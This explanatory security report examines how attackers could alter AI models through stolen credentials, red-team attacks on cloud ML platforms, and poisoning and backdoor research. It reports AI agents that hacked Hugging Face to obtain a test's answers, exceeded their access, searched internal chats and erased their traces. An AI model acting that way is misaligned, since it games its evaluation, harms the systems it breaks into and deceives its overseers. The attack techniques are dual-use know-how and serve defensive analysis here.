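According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the intrusion began in the data-processing pipeline, where programs called workers open datasets and prepare them for display and search. A malicious dataset exploited two flaws in this processing. One let the intruder read files on the worker, including its secrets and tokens, and the other let the intruder run code there.

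From the worker, the intruder gained control of the underlying machine and collected credentials for the cloud and for Hugging Face's clusters, groups of machines managed as one system. The credentials included a Kubernetes service account token, according to Willison (2026). The intruder then moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

The first identity misused here belonged to a program, so no one had to deceive an employee or steal a password. The identity was useful because the program held credentials that worked elsewhere. A program that opens strangers' files should hold as few such credentials as possible. The bank's data-preparation job has a similar weakness because it reads fraud reports written by customers, and its service account can write to the training table. If a malicious report could make the job run code, the report's author could write to the table too.

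On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not yet who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. They had been taking an internal test of hacking ability, built on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and had gone looking for the answers. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), dates the first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 on 13 July.

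The replay that accompanies the timeline, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), contains 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. That averages roughly 160 actions an hour over four and a half days, but the pace was very uneven and spiked on the third day, a Saturday. The activity ended after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. An agent can tolerate thousands of failures because it quickly replaces each failed attempt, though each one also gives the defender something to notice.

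Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion from a combination of several signals. Afterwards it closed the two flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and tightened the rules on which programs its clusters accept. SANS's *SEC536*, a security course description, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have delayed its response.

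### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

The investigators had Hugging Face's own logs from the machines that process datasets, the programs on those machines and the API. While working to stop the intrusion, they also retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. They matched the commands in those logs to events on Hugging Face's platform.

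The agents had encrypted much of the data they sent. Hugging Face first tried to decipher it with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The company then deciphered most of the data with GLM-5.2, an openly available language model. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. With AI agents reading the logs, Hugging Face did in hours what it estimates would usually take days.

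This account of an attack is exceptionally detailed but incomplete. The 17,613 actions are those Hugging Face could recover, and part of the detail came from the intruder's own records, which most victims never get. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation published on 25 September, reports that the agents also tried to remove traces of their work. The investigation used only public information and came out two months after the official timeline, but it still found many previously unreported behaviours, including searches of Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about the agents' test.

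### "No evidence of tampering" and "no ability to tamper"

Hugging Face reported on 16 July that its container images (packaged software ready to run) and published packages were "verified clean", and that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces. The first finding is stronger because it means someone checked the software. The second could rest on comparing every file with a trusted earlier copy, or on searching the logs and seeing nothing suspicious. Comparing the files would be much more convincing, but the disclosure does not specify which method Hugging Face used.

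By 27 July the company had given a more definite account, saying that the agents had accessed five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with the benchmark and a related benchmark, and had read some operational records of searches. It said no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

None of this shows that the agents could not alter a model. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the lack of any unauthorised release of the company's packages does not mean that "no write access existed". According to the timeline's summary, the agents got from the first worker into the cluster, the cloud platform, the internal network and the source-control system, which stores the company's code. Someone who can write to source control can often change what a company later builds and releases. Whether the agents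 could write there depends on the permissions of their credentials, which cannot be determined from a list of the systems they entered.

To answer the question, an investigator would list every credential the intruder held and everything each one could change. At the bank, a stolen token for the training service account would allow changes to model files, including those already approved. The bank would have to treat all of those files as suspect until it had compared them with copies or fingerprints that the training account could not alter. If it had kept none, it could honestly report only that it had found no evidence of tampering.

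OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and altering public models would not have helped them. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The fact that the models were left intact is therefore weak evidence of how well Hugging Face's defences would have held against someone trying to change one. The intrusion is probably better evidence of how far and how fast an attacker can get from a data-processing job than of how safe the models are.

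### What MITRE's database contains

The July 2026 release of ATLAS contains 68 case studies. MITRE labels 18 as incidents and 50 as exercises, in which researchers or red teams demonstrated an attack. Most of the case studies are therefore not evidence of what attackers have done to AI systems.

The labels are also a little rough. One of the 18 incidents is the 2020 exposure of the code repository of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company. A configuration error let anyone register an account, and the security researchers who got in found production credentials and keys to storage that held 70,000 video samples. MITRE observes that someone with access to the training data could have caused errors of their choosing in the deployed model, but it does not report that anyone did.

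Few of the 18 incidents involve either half of the route from a stolen account to an altered model.

| What the attackers did | Incidents (of 18) | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Used stolen or exposed credentials to enter AI services | 2 | LLMjacking; Storm-2139 |
| Used a compromised email account or an over-broad code token | 2 | LAMEHUG malware; Amazon Q |
| Poisoned data that a model learned from | 2 | VirusTotal; Tay |
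| Published model files that contained malware | 1 | Malicious models on Hugging Face |
| Used a stolen account to alter a model | 0 | None |

Between two and four of the incidents involved stolen accounts, depending on the definition. Storm-2139, a group that Microsoft sued, collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources, entered their accounts on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and bypassed its safeguards to produce illicit images. The group changed what the service would do for its own users but did not alter the underlying models. In the LAMEHUG case, Russian state hackers used a compromised Ukrainian government email account to send malware that queried a language model for commands, but they did not tamper with the model.

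The poisoning cases did not require a stolen account, because the models learned from material that the public could supply. Requiring every employee to use a passkey would not have made the poisoning harder. In 2016, Twitter users sent abusive messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, until it produced similar messages. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. In the 2020 case, someone uploaded many variants of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, where security companies share samples. Most of the variants would not run, yet several companies' products began to classify them as that ransomware.

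In one 2023 exercise, a security researcher deceived staff into giving him or her the ability to change their models. The researcher set up Hugging Face accounts in the names of real organisations. Employees mistook the accounts for official ones, asked to join and uploaded models, which the researcher could then have replaced with malicious versions. The researcher didn't need the employees' passwords because they uploaded the models to accounts the researcher already controlled. Checking who owned the accounts would have prevented this.

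ATLAS contains only a selection of cases. The July release omits the ByteDance case, which had been public for about 21 months, and the Hugging Face intrusion, which also happened in July. A zero in the table therefore means only that MITRE has not recorded such a case, and one may still have occurred.

### Rarity or poor detection

There appears to be no public incident in which an attacker deceived a person, took over an account and altered a model. This may be because attackers seldom attempt it, or because such attacks go undetected or undisclosed.

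The main evidence that tampering is rare is that, as far as anyone can tell, attackers have had opportunities to do it and not used them. Between September 2023 and early 2024, intruders exploited clusters that ran Ray, a program for spreading AI work across many machines. Ray's job interface required no login, and some owners had left it open to the internet. According to MITRE, the attacks had gone on for at least seven months before researchers reported them, and the researchers valued the compromised machines at nearly a billion dollars. The intruders could run their own code where companies ran AI jobs, which is more than most stolen accounts allow. MITRE's description mentions stolen information and computing power but no altered models. This fits the pattern of the account thefts, in which intruders had quicker ways to make money than tampering with models.

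The same case supports the other explanation, because owners who failed for seven months to notice strangers running programs on their machines could easily have missed a small change to a dataset. Most of the known changes to models and their instructions came to light because they had conspicuous effects, which a dormant backdoor would not have. Tay's and Grok's public output embarrassed their owners, and the intern allegedly disrupted colleagues' work.

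Companies also have reason to keep quiet about the interference they find. In the best-known case of training sabotage, ByteDance dismissed its intern in August but did not confirm it until October, after rumours had spread. If nobody had posted about it, the case might still be unknown outside the company.

The absence of public reports is evidence against noisy attacks but almost none against quiet ones. In an invented example, attackers have altered models through stolen accounts at five companies. If each case had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that all five would stay hidden would be about 3% (0.5⁵). If each had only a 10% chance, it would be 59% (0.9⁵).

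For crude sabotage through stolen accounts, rarity is probably the better explanation. Failed training runs and falling scores attract attention, so repeated sabotage by an outsider at several companies would have been hard to keep secret. For backdoors and other subversion, the public record is not enough to tell which of the two explanations is right. Better evidence would come from companies that, after every serious account takeover, checked their models against records the intruder could not have changed and published the results even when they found nothing.

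## Red-team demonstrations on cloud machine-learning platforms

Red teams have used stolen accounts to alter companies' models with the companies' permission, though real attackers may never have done so. Such a demonstration proves that someone with a credential can reach a model under the settings the testers describe, but it doesn't show how many companies have those settings or whether real attackers use the same route.

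### IBM's scenarios on SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning

Hawkins describes seven scenarios that IBM's red team has carried out for clients, all of which depend on a valid credential. Two involve MLflow, a program that tracks experiments and can also serve as a model registry.

| Starting credential | Permission that sufficed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist's Azure Machine Learning login, taken from a workstation | Open a notebook that contained an MLflow password | Access to the experiment tracker |
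| The MLflow password | Read the MLflow registry | Stolen model files |
| Token for a code repository, found on a file share | Edit the repository | Changed training code, which ran on SageMaker |
| AWS key from a public GitHub account | Full access to SageMaker | Changed start-up settings of a notebook |
| AWS key from a public GitLab account | Read-only access to SageMaker and S3 | Stolen model files |
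| Stolen AWS key | Read-only access to SageMaker, full access to S3 | Replaced file of a registered model |
| Data scientist's session token, obtained with a device code | The data scientist's own permissions | Replaced file of a registered model on Azure |

In the device-code scenario, the red team tricked a data scientist into approving a login and received a session token for Azure. The team then listed the models that the data scientist could access, downloaded one and uploaded a malicious file in its place. When the model was next deployed, code in the file ran and gave the team control of the machine that served predictions. Switching off device codes for data scientists would have kept the team from getting the token, and a rule against overwriting the files of registered models would have kept it from replacing the model.

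Hawkins calls this model poisoning, but the uploaded file was a simple proof of concept that replaced the model to run the team's program, not a working model with hidden behaviour. The scenario therefore shows that one stolen account can be enough to replace a model with another file. It is much weaker evidence that an intruder could plant a backdoor that survives a company's tests. Hawkins does not report how many clients the team tested, how often attempts failed or whether the clients' staff noticed. He advises other testers to make such swaps outside production, where the usual release checks may not apply.

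Hawkins lists the minimum permissions for the SageMaker attacks as AWS's ready-made policies, but the true minimum is probably lower. Full access to S3 covers every bucket in the account, while each attack writes to only one place. A company that replaces the broad policy with a narrow one could still be exposed if the narrow policy allows writing to the model bucket.

IBM's team had published a companion paper, *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, in January 2025. In it, Hawkins and Thompson wrote that public research had not yet covered attacks on these platforms with stolen credentials. Their attacks included changing training data, but the examples they illustrate are thefts. In one, they took Google login tokens from a machine-learning engineer's workstation and copied every model the engineer could reach on Vertex AI. Public testing of this route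 is therefore only about two years old, so a platform may lack a published demonstration only because it has had little attention.

### Replacing the file behind a registry entry

In the S3 scenario, the stolen key gave the team read-only access to SageMaker, which they used to find where a registered model's file was stored. The key's storage permission let them replace the file without changing the registry entry.

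At the bank, any account with write access to the bucket can overwrite an approved model, just as the training account can. An administrator who lists only those with permission to change the registry would therefore miss this attacker. The administrator would need to list everyone who can write to the bucket, which may include people and programs that have nothing to do with machine learning, such as an analyst with a general storage role or a backup program. Hawkins recommends restricting access to the storage behind the registry and verifying models' integrity, which model signing can automate.

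Azure Machine Learning stores customers' notebooks in a linked storage account. According to *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)*, by the security-testing company NetSPI, anyone who can read and write to that account can change the notebooks, whatever their permissions in the machine-learning service. If a notebook runs on a schedule, the changed code runs without anyone opening it. NetSPI also found that people with the service's Reader role could obtain the storage account's keys and so gain write access. Microsoft promptly fixed that flaw.

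Orca Security, another security company, tested the pipelines with a user who had access only to the storage account. Azure Machine Learning kept a small script there for each step of a pipeline, and the test user replaced one. At the next scheduled run, the service ran the new script on the pipeline's machine with that machine's permissions. In one configuration, the script could act as the machine's creator, who owned the whole Azure subscription, and Orca used this to make the test user an owner too. This escalation relied on single sign-on for the machine, which was on by default.

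Microsoft told Orca that this was intended behaviour, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the machine. It updated its documentation to explain this and changed the service so that each job uses a snapshot of the code, which means later edits in storage no longer affect existing or scheduled jobs. Orca considers the weakness essentially fixed, but still advises customers to restrict write access because future jobs could be affected.

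A similar snapshot would be a good way to protect finished models too. If the deployment program froze a copy of the model at approval and the bank's live service loaded that copy, an intruder who overwrote the original file would not change the model that scores customers' payments.

### Jobs that can do more than the people who start them

Tests on Vertex AI have shown that when customers keep Google's default settings, a training job can do much more than the employee who started it.

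In 2024, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, started with only the permission to create a custom training job. *ModeLeak* reports that the job ran as one of Google's service agents, which could read, write, create and delete storage buckets throughout the customer's project and had access to all its BigQuery tables. The researchers used the agent to read and export data. An attacker with a stolen account could also have used this access to change the training data of models that the account had no permission to touch.

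The same research found a second flaw, which let a deployed malicious model read every other model deployed in the project, including adapters (the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model). The permissions were read-only, so an attacker could steal models this way but not tamper with them. Google fixed both flaws.

*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) describes two ways for a user with few permissions to obtain the credentials of a service agent on Vertex AI. The more serious one for training affects clusters that run Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines. A user with the Viewer role, which is meant for looking at resources, could use Google's web console to open a command line on the cluster's main machine, with full control of that machine. The user could then obtain a token for the service agent attached to it.

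Shparaga and Hasson found that the token could not use the powerful permissions over other identities that the service agent's role includes, but it could still read and write storage buckets and BigQuery data. If the bank used such a cluster and gave an auditor the Viewer role, an attacker who took over the auditor's account could rewrite the training table.

The other finding concerns Agent Engine, where customers run AI agents. Someone with permission to update an agent could add code to it and then act as its service agent, which could read users' chat sessions and files in storage.

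Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", though it passed their report to its product team. When they published in January 2026, the defaults were unchanged. Google's position is easier to defend for Agent Engine than for the Viewer role. Permission to update an agent is in effect permission to supply its code, but an administrator who grants the Viewer role would reasonably expect that the user cannot change anything. Until Google changes the default, Shparaga and Hasson advise customers to withhold the relevant permissions from viewers who do not need to use the cluster.

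Because these weaknesses come from defaults, they are probably more common than ones that require an administrator's mistake. But the Ray finding applies only to projects that have such a cluster, and Shparaga and Hasson do not estimate how many do.

### Code that training fetches automatically

An attacker can change a training job without an account on the platform that runs it. In the IBM scenario that began with a repository token, the token was for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing and building code, but the training ran on Amazon's SageMaker. The red team edited a project file in the repository and gained access to the SageMaker machine when the training environment fetched and ran the new version.

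Even perfect access rules on AWS would not have prevented this change, because the attacker made it in Azure DevOps. On AWS, the usual job would have started under the usual service account. The company could have stopped the change in Azure DevOps by requiring a second person to approve edits to training code, or earlier by using a short-lived token and keeping it off the file share.

Hawkins says that training environments commonly fetch and run updated code automatically, but gives no figures. In other companies, staff fetch the changes themselves, which is safer only if they read the changes before running the code.

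According to Hawkins, the credentials on that machine often give access to the experiment tracker and company data stores. So an intruder who starts with permission to edit one repository may also be able to change the training data or the run records.

Notebooks have a similar weakness, because SageMaker lets an administrator set a script that runs each time a notebook's machine starts. In another of IBM's scenarios, the team used a stolen key with full access to SageMaker to attach its own script to an existing notebook, and gained full control of the machine when it restarted. A data scientist who opened the notebook afterwards could have found its code unchanged. If only a few platform engineers had been allowed to change start-up scripts, a key stolen from anyone else would not have worked for this attack.

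### Model files that can run code

IBM's red team gained control of a machine through replaced model files because of the files' format. Many Python programs save models with pickle, a standard tool that turns a program's objects into a file. Loading the file rebuilds the objects, and the file can include instructions that run during this process, so loading an untrusted pickle file means running an untrusted program.

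*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines the methods that five popular frameworks recommend for saving models. Six of the 13 methods it lists can run arbitrary code by design.

| Framework | Can run arbitrary code by design | More restricted alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | Older HDF5 files; newer files with "safe mode" off | Newer files with "safe mode" on; weights alone |
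| TensorFlow | SavedModel | Training checkpoints |
| PyTorch | Full pickle loading | Weights-only loading |
| scikit-learn | Pickle and its variants | Skops; ONNX |
| XGBoost | Pickle | JSON or its binary version |

The restricted alternatives are better but do not guarantee security. Digregorio and colleagues examined methods that are advertised as secure and still save a complete model. They found six previously undisclosed flaws, each of which let an attacker run arbitrary code through a model file. Some were in Keras's "safe mode". The researchers also surveyed practitioners and found that security-focused names and documentation made people feel safer than the methods justified.

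Saving only the weights avoids much of the problem, because the file then contains little besides numbers. But the user has to get the code that defines the model from somewhere else, so the company must protect that code too.

Scanning helps against known attack techniques, and Hugging Face scans every uploaded file for malware and checks pickle files for suspicious contents. MITRE records two malicious models that Hugging Face's pickle scanner failed to flag. Hugging Face then removed them and improved the scanner. Its scanners don't check files that an intruder swaps inside a company's own bucket.

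Safer formats protect the machine that loads a model, but they don't prevent tampering with the model itself. An attacker who can overwrite the file can substitute different weights in the same format, and the file will load normally. If the bank moved its fraud-detection model from pickle to JSON, IBM's attack would probably fail, but an attacker with write access could still install a model that ignored certain payments.

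### Employees who joined a false company page

In IBM's device-code scenario, the attacker deceived a data scientist with a trick that works on any office worker. In the 2023 "organization confusion" exercise, employees uploaded models to fake company pages on Hugging Face. That exercise depended on how machine-learning teams share their work, and it started partly by accident.

Hugging Face let any user create an organisation account, a shared page for a team's models, under any unclaimed name. According to the security researcher's own account (5stars217, 2023), the original plan was only to make malicious models look credible by publishing them under real companies' names. The researcher was surprised when engineers from those companies asked to join the organisation accounts.

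As the owner of each page, the researcher could change even the private models that employees uploaded there. The researcher didn't need to persuade anyone to try an unfamiliar model, because the employees' colleagues already trusted these ones. This happened repeatedly and at different companies, though 5stars217 gives no count.

Hugging Face had a "verified" mark for organisations that had proved a link to a company's email domain. The false pages lacked it, but in the researcher's experience this made no difference to how people behaved. People rarely notice that a mark is missing, especially if they don't know it exists, and the researcher did not know about it for most of the exercise.

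*Practicalities of Malicious Models*, a March 2024 follow-up by 5stars217, calls organization confusion the most effective way the researcher had found to get malicious models in front of people. The owner of a fake company page could also invite employees by email, and the invitation looked official because Hugging Face sent it. The researcher proposed that invitations should come from the person inviting, that anyone who creates a company's page should need an email address at that company, and that Hugging Face should look for several company pages run from the same session.

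It was still unclear who owned some names in May 2025, when developers at Debian (2025), a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, were trying to find out who had claimed the Debian name on Hugging Face. One contacted the company, which had him create a temporary organisation and asked for at least five members in it before the claim could go ahead. Another added his official Debian address to his profile to see whether that would give him access, but it did not. The unknown owner may have been a well-meaning Debian user, but the developers had no quick way to tell.

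It is less clear how far the researcher got inside the companies. MITRE's step-by-step account reports that the researcher put malware in a model and used the resulting access to look for passwords and keys, but only that the researcher "could have" searched for other models in the victim's environment. The researcher also edited Llama 2, an openly available language model, to give Sydney as the capital of Australia. This proof of concept showed that a model's answers were easy to alter, but it did not change a victim's product. The exercise is therefore strong evidence that employees will hand over write access to their models, but weaker evidence about what an attacker could do next.

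One company's security staff detected an early version of the malware. The investigator thought the activity might be normal for machine-learning training and suggested confirming this with the user. According to 5stars217, the matter went no further. The mistake was understandable because training machines run so much unusual code. An investigator could avoid it by examining the unfamiliar program, which 5stars217 says a common malware scan would have identified.

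Passkeys would not have helped the employees, because they logged in to the real Hugging Face with their own accounts and revealed no credentials. A company can protect itself by claiming its name on each public model site, telling staff which page is genuine, and forbidding uploads of private models anywhere else.

### A flaw that needed no stolen account

In March 2026, Unit 42 told Google about a flaw in the software that customers use to upload models to Vertex AI. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes how an outsider could have replaced a model during its upload without entering the customer's project or deceiving anyone, so protecting employees' accounts would not have prevented the attack.

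When a customer uploaded a model without choosing a bucket, the software used a default bucket named after the customer's project ID and region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, and the software did not check who owned the bucket. An attacker who had already created a bucket with that name would receive the customer's model and could replace the file before Google's service agent collected it. In Unit 42's tests, the agent took about 2.5 seconds to collect the file, and an automated program replaced it roughly a second before then.

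After the customer deployed the model, the attacker's code ran and obtained the credentials of a service account in a Google-managed project. In the test, this account could read models from other deployments in that project and list the names of the customer's BigQuery tables.

The attack worked only if the customer relied on the default bucket and did not already have it in that region. The attacker also needed a Google Cloud project and the customer's project ID, which is often public. Unit 42 confirmed the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the software; 1.140.0 was the latest version when it tested.

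Google gave the report top priority. On 31 March it released a version that added a random part to the bucket's name, and on 15 April it released version 1.148.0, which also checks the bucket's owner. Unit 42 advises customers to use that version or later and to name their own bucket, and does not mention any real attack that used the flaw.

Before the fix, a bank with passkeys for every employee and least privilege for every account could still have lost control of its model on its first upload. Some defences work against a swapped model however the attacker obtained write access. For example, the bank could record a fingerprint of the model file before upload and have the live service refuse any file that does not match.

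Unit 42 found that when an organisation or author deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old name. A pipeline that fetches a model by author and model name could then receive a stranger's model, even though nobody had broken into the original account. A company can avoid this by keeping a checked copy of each outside model in its own storage.

### How common the weak settings are

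Few of these demonstrations include a count of exposed companies. Orca estimates that at least 33% of Azure customers use Azure Machine Learning, but that figure does not measure how many customers have given the wrong people write access to storage.

Container registries store packaged software that is ready to run. The security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 that their owners had meant to keep private but had left open to the internet. About 70% of them, or roughly 5,600, allowed anyone to upload as well as download, so a stranger could have replaced their contents without a stolen credential. Trend Micro's researchers downloaded over 20,000 packages and found 1,453 different AI models in them, including models for recognising faces and identity documents.

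An attacker could have uploaded an altered package under the original's name and waited for an automated build pipeline to fetch it. Requiring a login to upload would have prevented this. The search found thousands of registries with this weak setting, but it doesn't show what share of all registries has it, because the same method can't count the properly closed ones.

Trend Micro, which submitted the case to ATLAS, describes it as based on "a real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE classifies it as an exercise. According to MITRE, the researchers found the registries, downloaded the packages and gained full access to the models. MITRE says only that an adversary "could" change the weights and upload an altered package. The exposed registries were real, but neither account identifies an altered model.

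## Laboratory experiments on altered models and the tests meant to catch them

The model files that IBM's red team swapped in only ran a program on the machine that loaded them. A more patient intruder would install a working model with a backdoor. Researchers have built such models in laboratories, where they know what they changed and can check which tests detect it. Nearly all of these experiments use language models, and none began with a stolen account.

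### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 reliably planted a backdoor at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

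The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The documents' share of the training set shrinks as the set grows.

| Model | Training set | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035%, or one token in 29,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016%, or one token in 620,000 |

If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to do to the largest model what 250 did to the smallest. A company therefore can't rely on a large dataset to dilute the poison.

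All 72 models had the same simple backdoor, which made them produce gibberish after a particular phrase. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German, and used fine-tuning, a later and shorter round of training, to make assistants answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test elaborate behaviour, or whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

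Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) filled part of this gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models of up to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned only the pretraining data, used clean data for the later stages, and turned the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command of the attacker's choice when a hidden condition was met. They tried each test prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent ran the command at least once. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model's success rate was 92.7% under one hidden condition and 10.5% under another.

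For the harder condition, Hu and colleagues also tested a much smaller set of 2,500 poisoned documents, or about 500,000 tokens. In a single training run, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues needed slightly less poisoned text to produce gibberish reliably, so 250 documents are not enough for every kind of backdoor. However, larger models were easier to poison, and the most advanced models are far larger than any in either study.

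Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted in fine-tuning stopped working after a further round of clean training on human preferences. The two results concern different backdoors, planted at different stages, and a company that has just discovered an intrusion would not know which kind of backdoor it had.

These small numbers matter most to outsiders, who have to get each document past a company's filters. For an intruder with a data engineer's account at the bank, the altered preparation code could mislabel as many payments as the attack required. The only limit would be the point at which the training table began to look odd or the model's scores began to fall.

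### Why performance tests catch sabotage and miss backdoors

Ordinary evaluation reveals almost no sign of these backdoors. After the first stage of training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On prompts without the hidden condition, the finished agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples.

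The bank's test has the same weakness. Suppose an intruder's backdoor approves any payment with a combination of details that occurs in one honest payment in a million. A test set of 100,000 past payments has about a 10% chance of containing such a payment. If it contains one, the payment is probably honest, so approving it counts as correct.

Sabotage lowers a model's test scores, and crude damage to its weights can also be detected by inspecting the file or by comparison with the training records. Banerjee and Aarne note that setting weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern of zeros, and that adding random noise raises the model's error well above the values logged with earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). This second check works only if the intruder could not also edit the log.

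Catching sabotage does not prevent all of the harm. If an intruder sabotaged the bank's candidate model every night, the deployment program would reject each one and keep using an ageing model while fraudsters changed their methods.

### Questioning a model that has a secret loyalty

Auditors can go beyond benchmarks and search a model for hidden behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how well this works in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned openly available models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. The models encouraged users to act on extreme views when doing so would help the politician, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. At each size, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations designed to activate it, in at most 2.5% of conversations where the condition was absent, and in at most 1% of conversations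 about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five fixed techniques. The auditor asked the model directly about its loyalty, wrote the beginning of its answer, wrote the beginning of its private notes, had it continue text outside the usual chat format, or let it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. All five are black-box techniques, in which the auditor sees what the model writes but not its weights. The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. They repeated the audits with five different amounts of information.

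| What the auditor knew | Best detection rate of any fixed technique | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| When this loyalty activates, but not whom it favours | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| Whom it favours, but not when it activates | 17% | Scores close to those of unaltered models |
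| Both | Not a real audit | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of conversations |

Each rate for a fixed technique comes from only 30 answers, so 17% means five answers. The zeros are more convincing when combined, because none of the three models' 1,350 answers in the top three rows revealed any loyalty. The last row is less encouraging for defenders than it looks, because at that level the unaltered 1.5-billion-parameter model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, more than the altered model of the same size.

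An auditor who doesn't know whom a model favours could test many candidates. With 50 possible beneficiaries, 20 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical and advise auditors to start with the most likely suspects. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly argues that a loyalty to one particular party gives defenders a starting point that more general misbehaviour does not.

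A suspicious preference in a model does not prove tampering. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions in July 2025. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to information the model had about who made it.

Audits have done better on other hidden behaviours. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), auditors looked for facts that a model had learned to conceal, such as the user's gender. Writing the beginning of the model's answer was the most effective approach in two of three settings. The same approach found nothing in Lamerton and Roger's three main models, even when the auditor knew the politician's name. A concealed fact may be easier to draw out than a narrow loyalty because it affects far more of the model's answers.

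Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box tests inadequate and think white-box methods, which examine a model's weights and internal activity, are more promising. The evidence is mixed. White-box methods were the most effective in the remaining setting of the secret-knowledge study. But when Anthropic tested 13 sets of auditing tools on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, black-box tools in which a second model wrote varied prompts did best. White-box tools helped mainly with the easier models. A company that suspects tampering should probably use both, and should not treat a clean result from either as proof that the model is untampered.

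### Inspecting the training data

Reading the training data worked better for Lamerton and Roger than questioning the finished models. They trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on sets with different shares of poisoned conversations, and the loyalty still appeared in 55% to 65% of the conversations designed to activate it. They then had a language model read 100 random conversations from each set and rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

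| Share of the training set that was poisoned | Poisoned conversations among those rated 5 |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 1 of 3 |

These counts are very small, and they do not show how many poisoned conversations got lower ratings. But one true find is enough to start an investigation, and the audits without the politician's name made none.

Checking a random sample of 100 documents is useful only when many of the documents are poisoned. In Souly and colleagues' largest training set, such a sample would have had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of including one of the 250 poisoned documents, assuming that clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones. The company would have to check every document. Even then, Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a filter that removes 99.9% of the poison may not be enough, because the attacker can supply a thousand times as much.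 They estimate that this larger amount would still be only about 0.0003% of the training text for a very large model.

Poisoned data can also look harmless. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a hidden preference survived 11 defences applied to the fine-tuning data, including a filter designed with full knowledge of the attack. However, their main datasets were entirely poisoned and their backdoor datasets were half poisoned. An intruder would have to replace much of a company's dataset to match those conditions, and a reliable record of who wrote to the dataset would expose a change of that size even if every example looked harmless.

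An intruder inside the pipeline might also weaken the filter. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad examples that a working filter should remove, so that staff notice if any get through.

### Changes that leave the data clean

Inspecting the training data, however thoroughly, will not detect an intruder who changes only the training code or the finished weights. Modified code can change what the model learns from unaltered examples, and replacement weights need not have been trained on the company's data.

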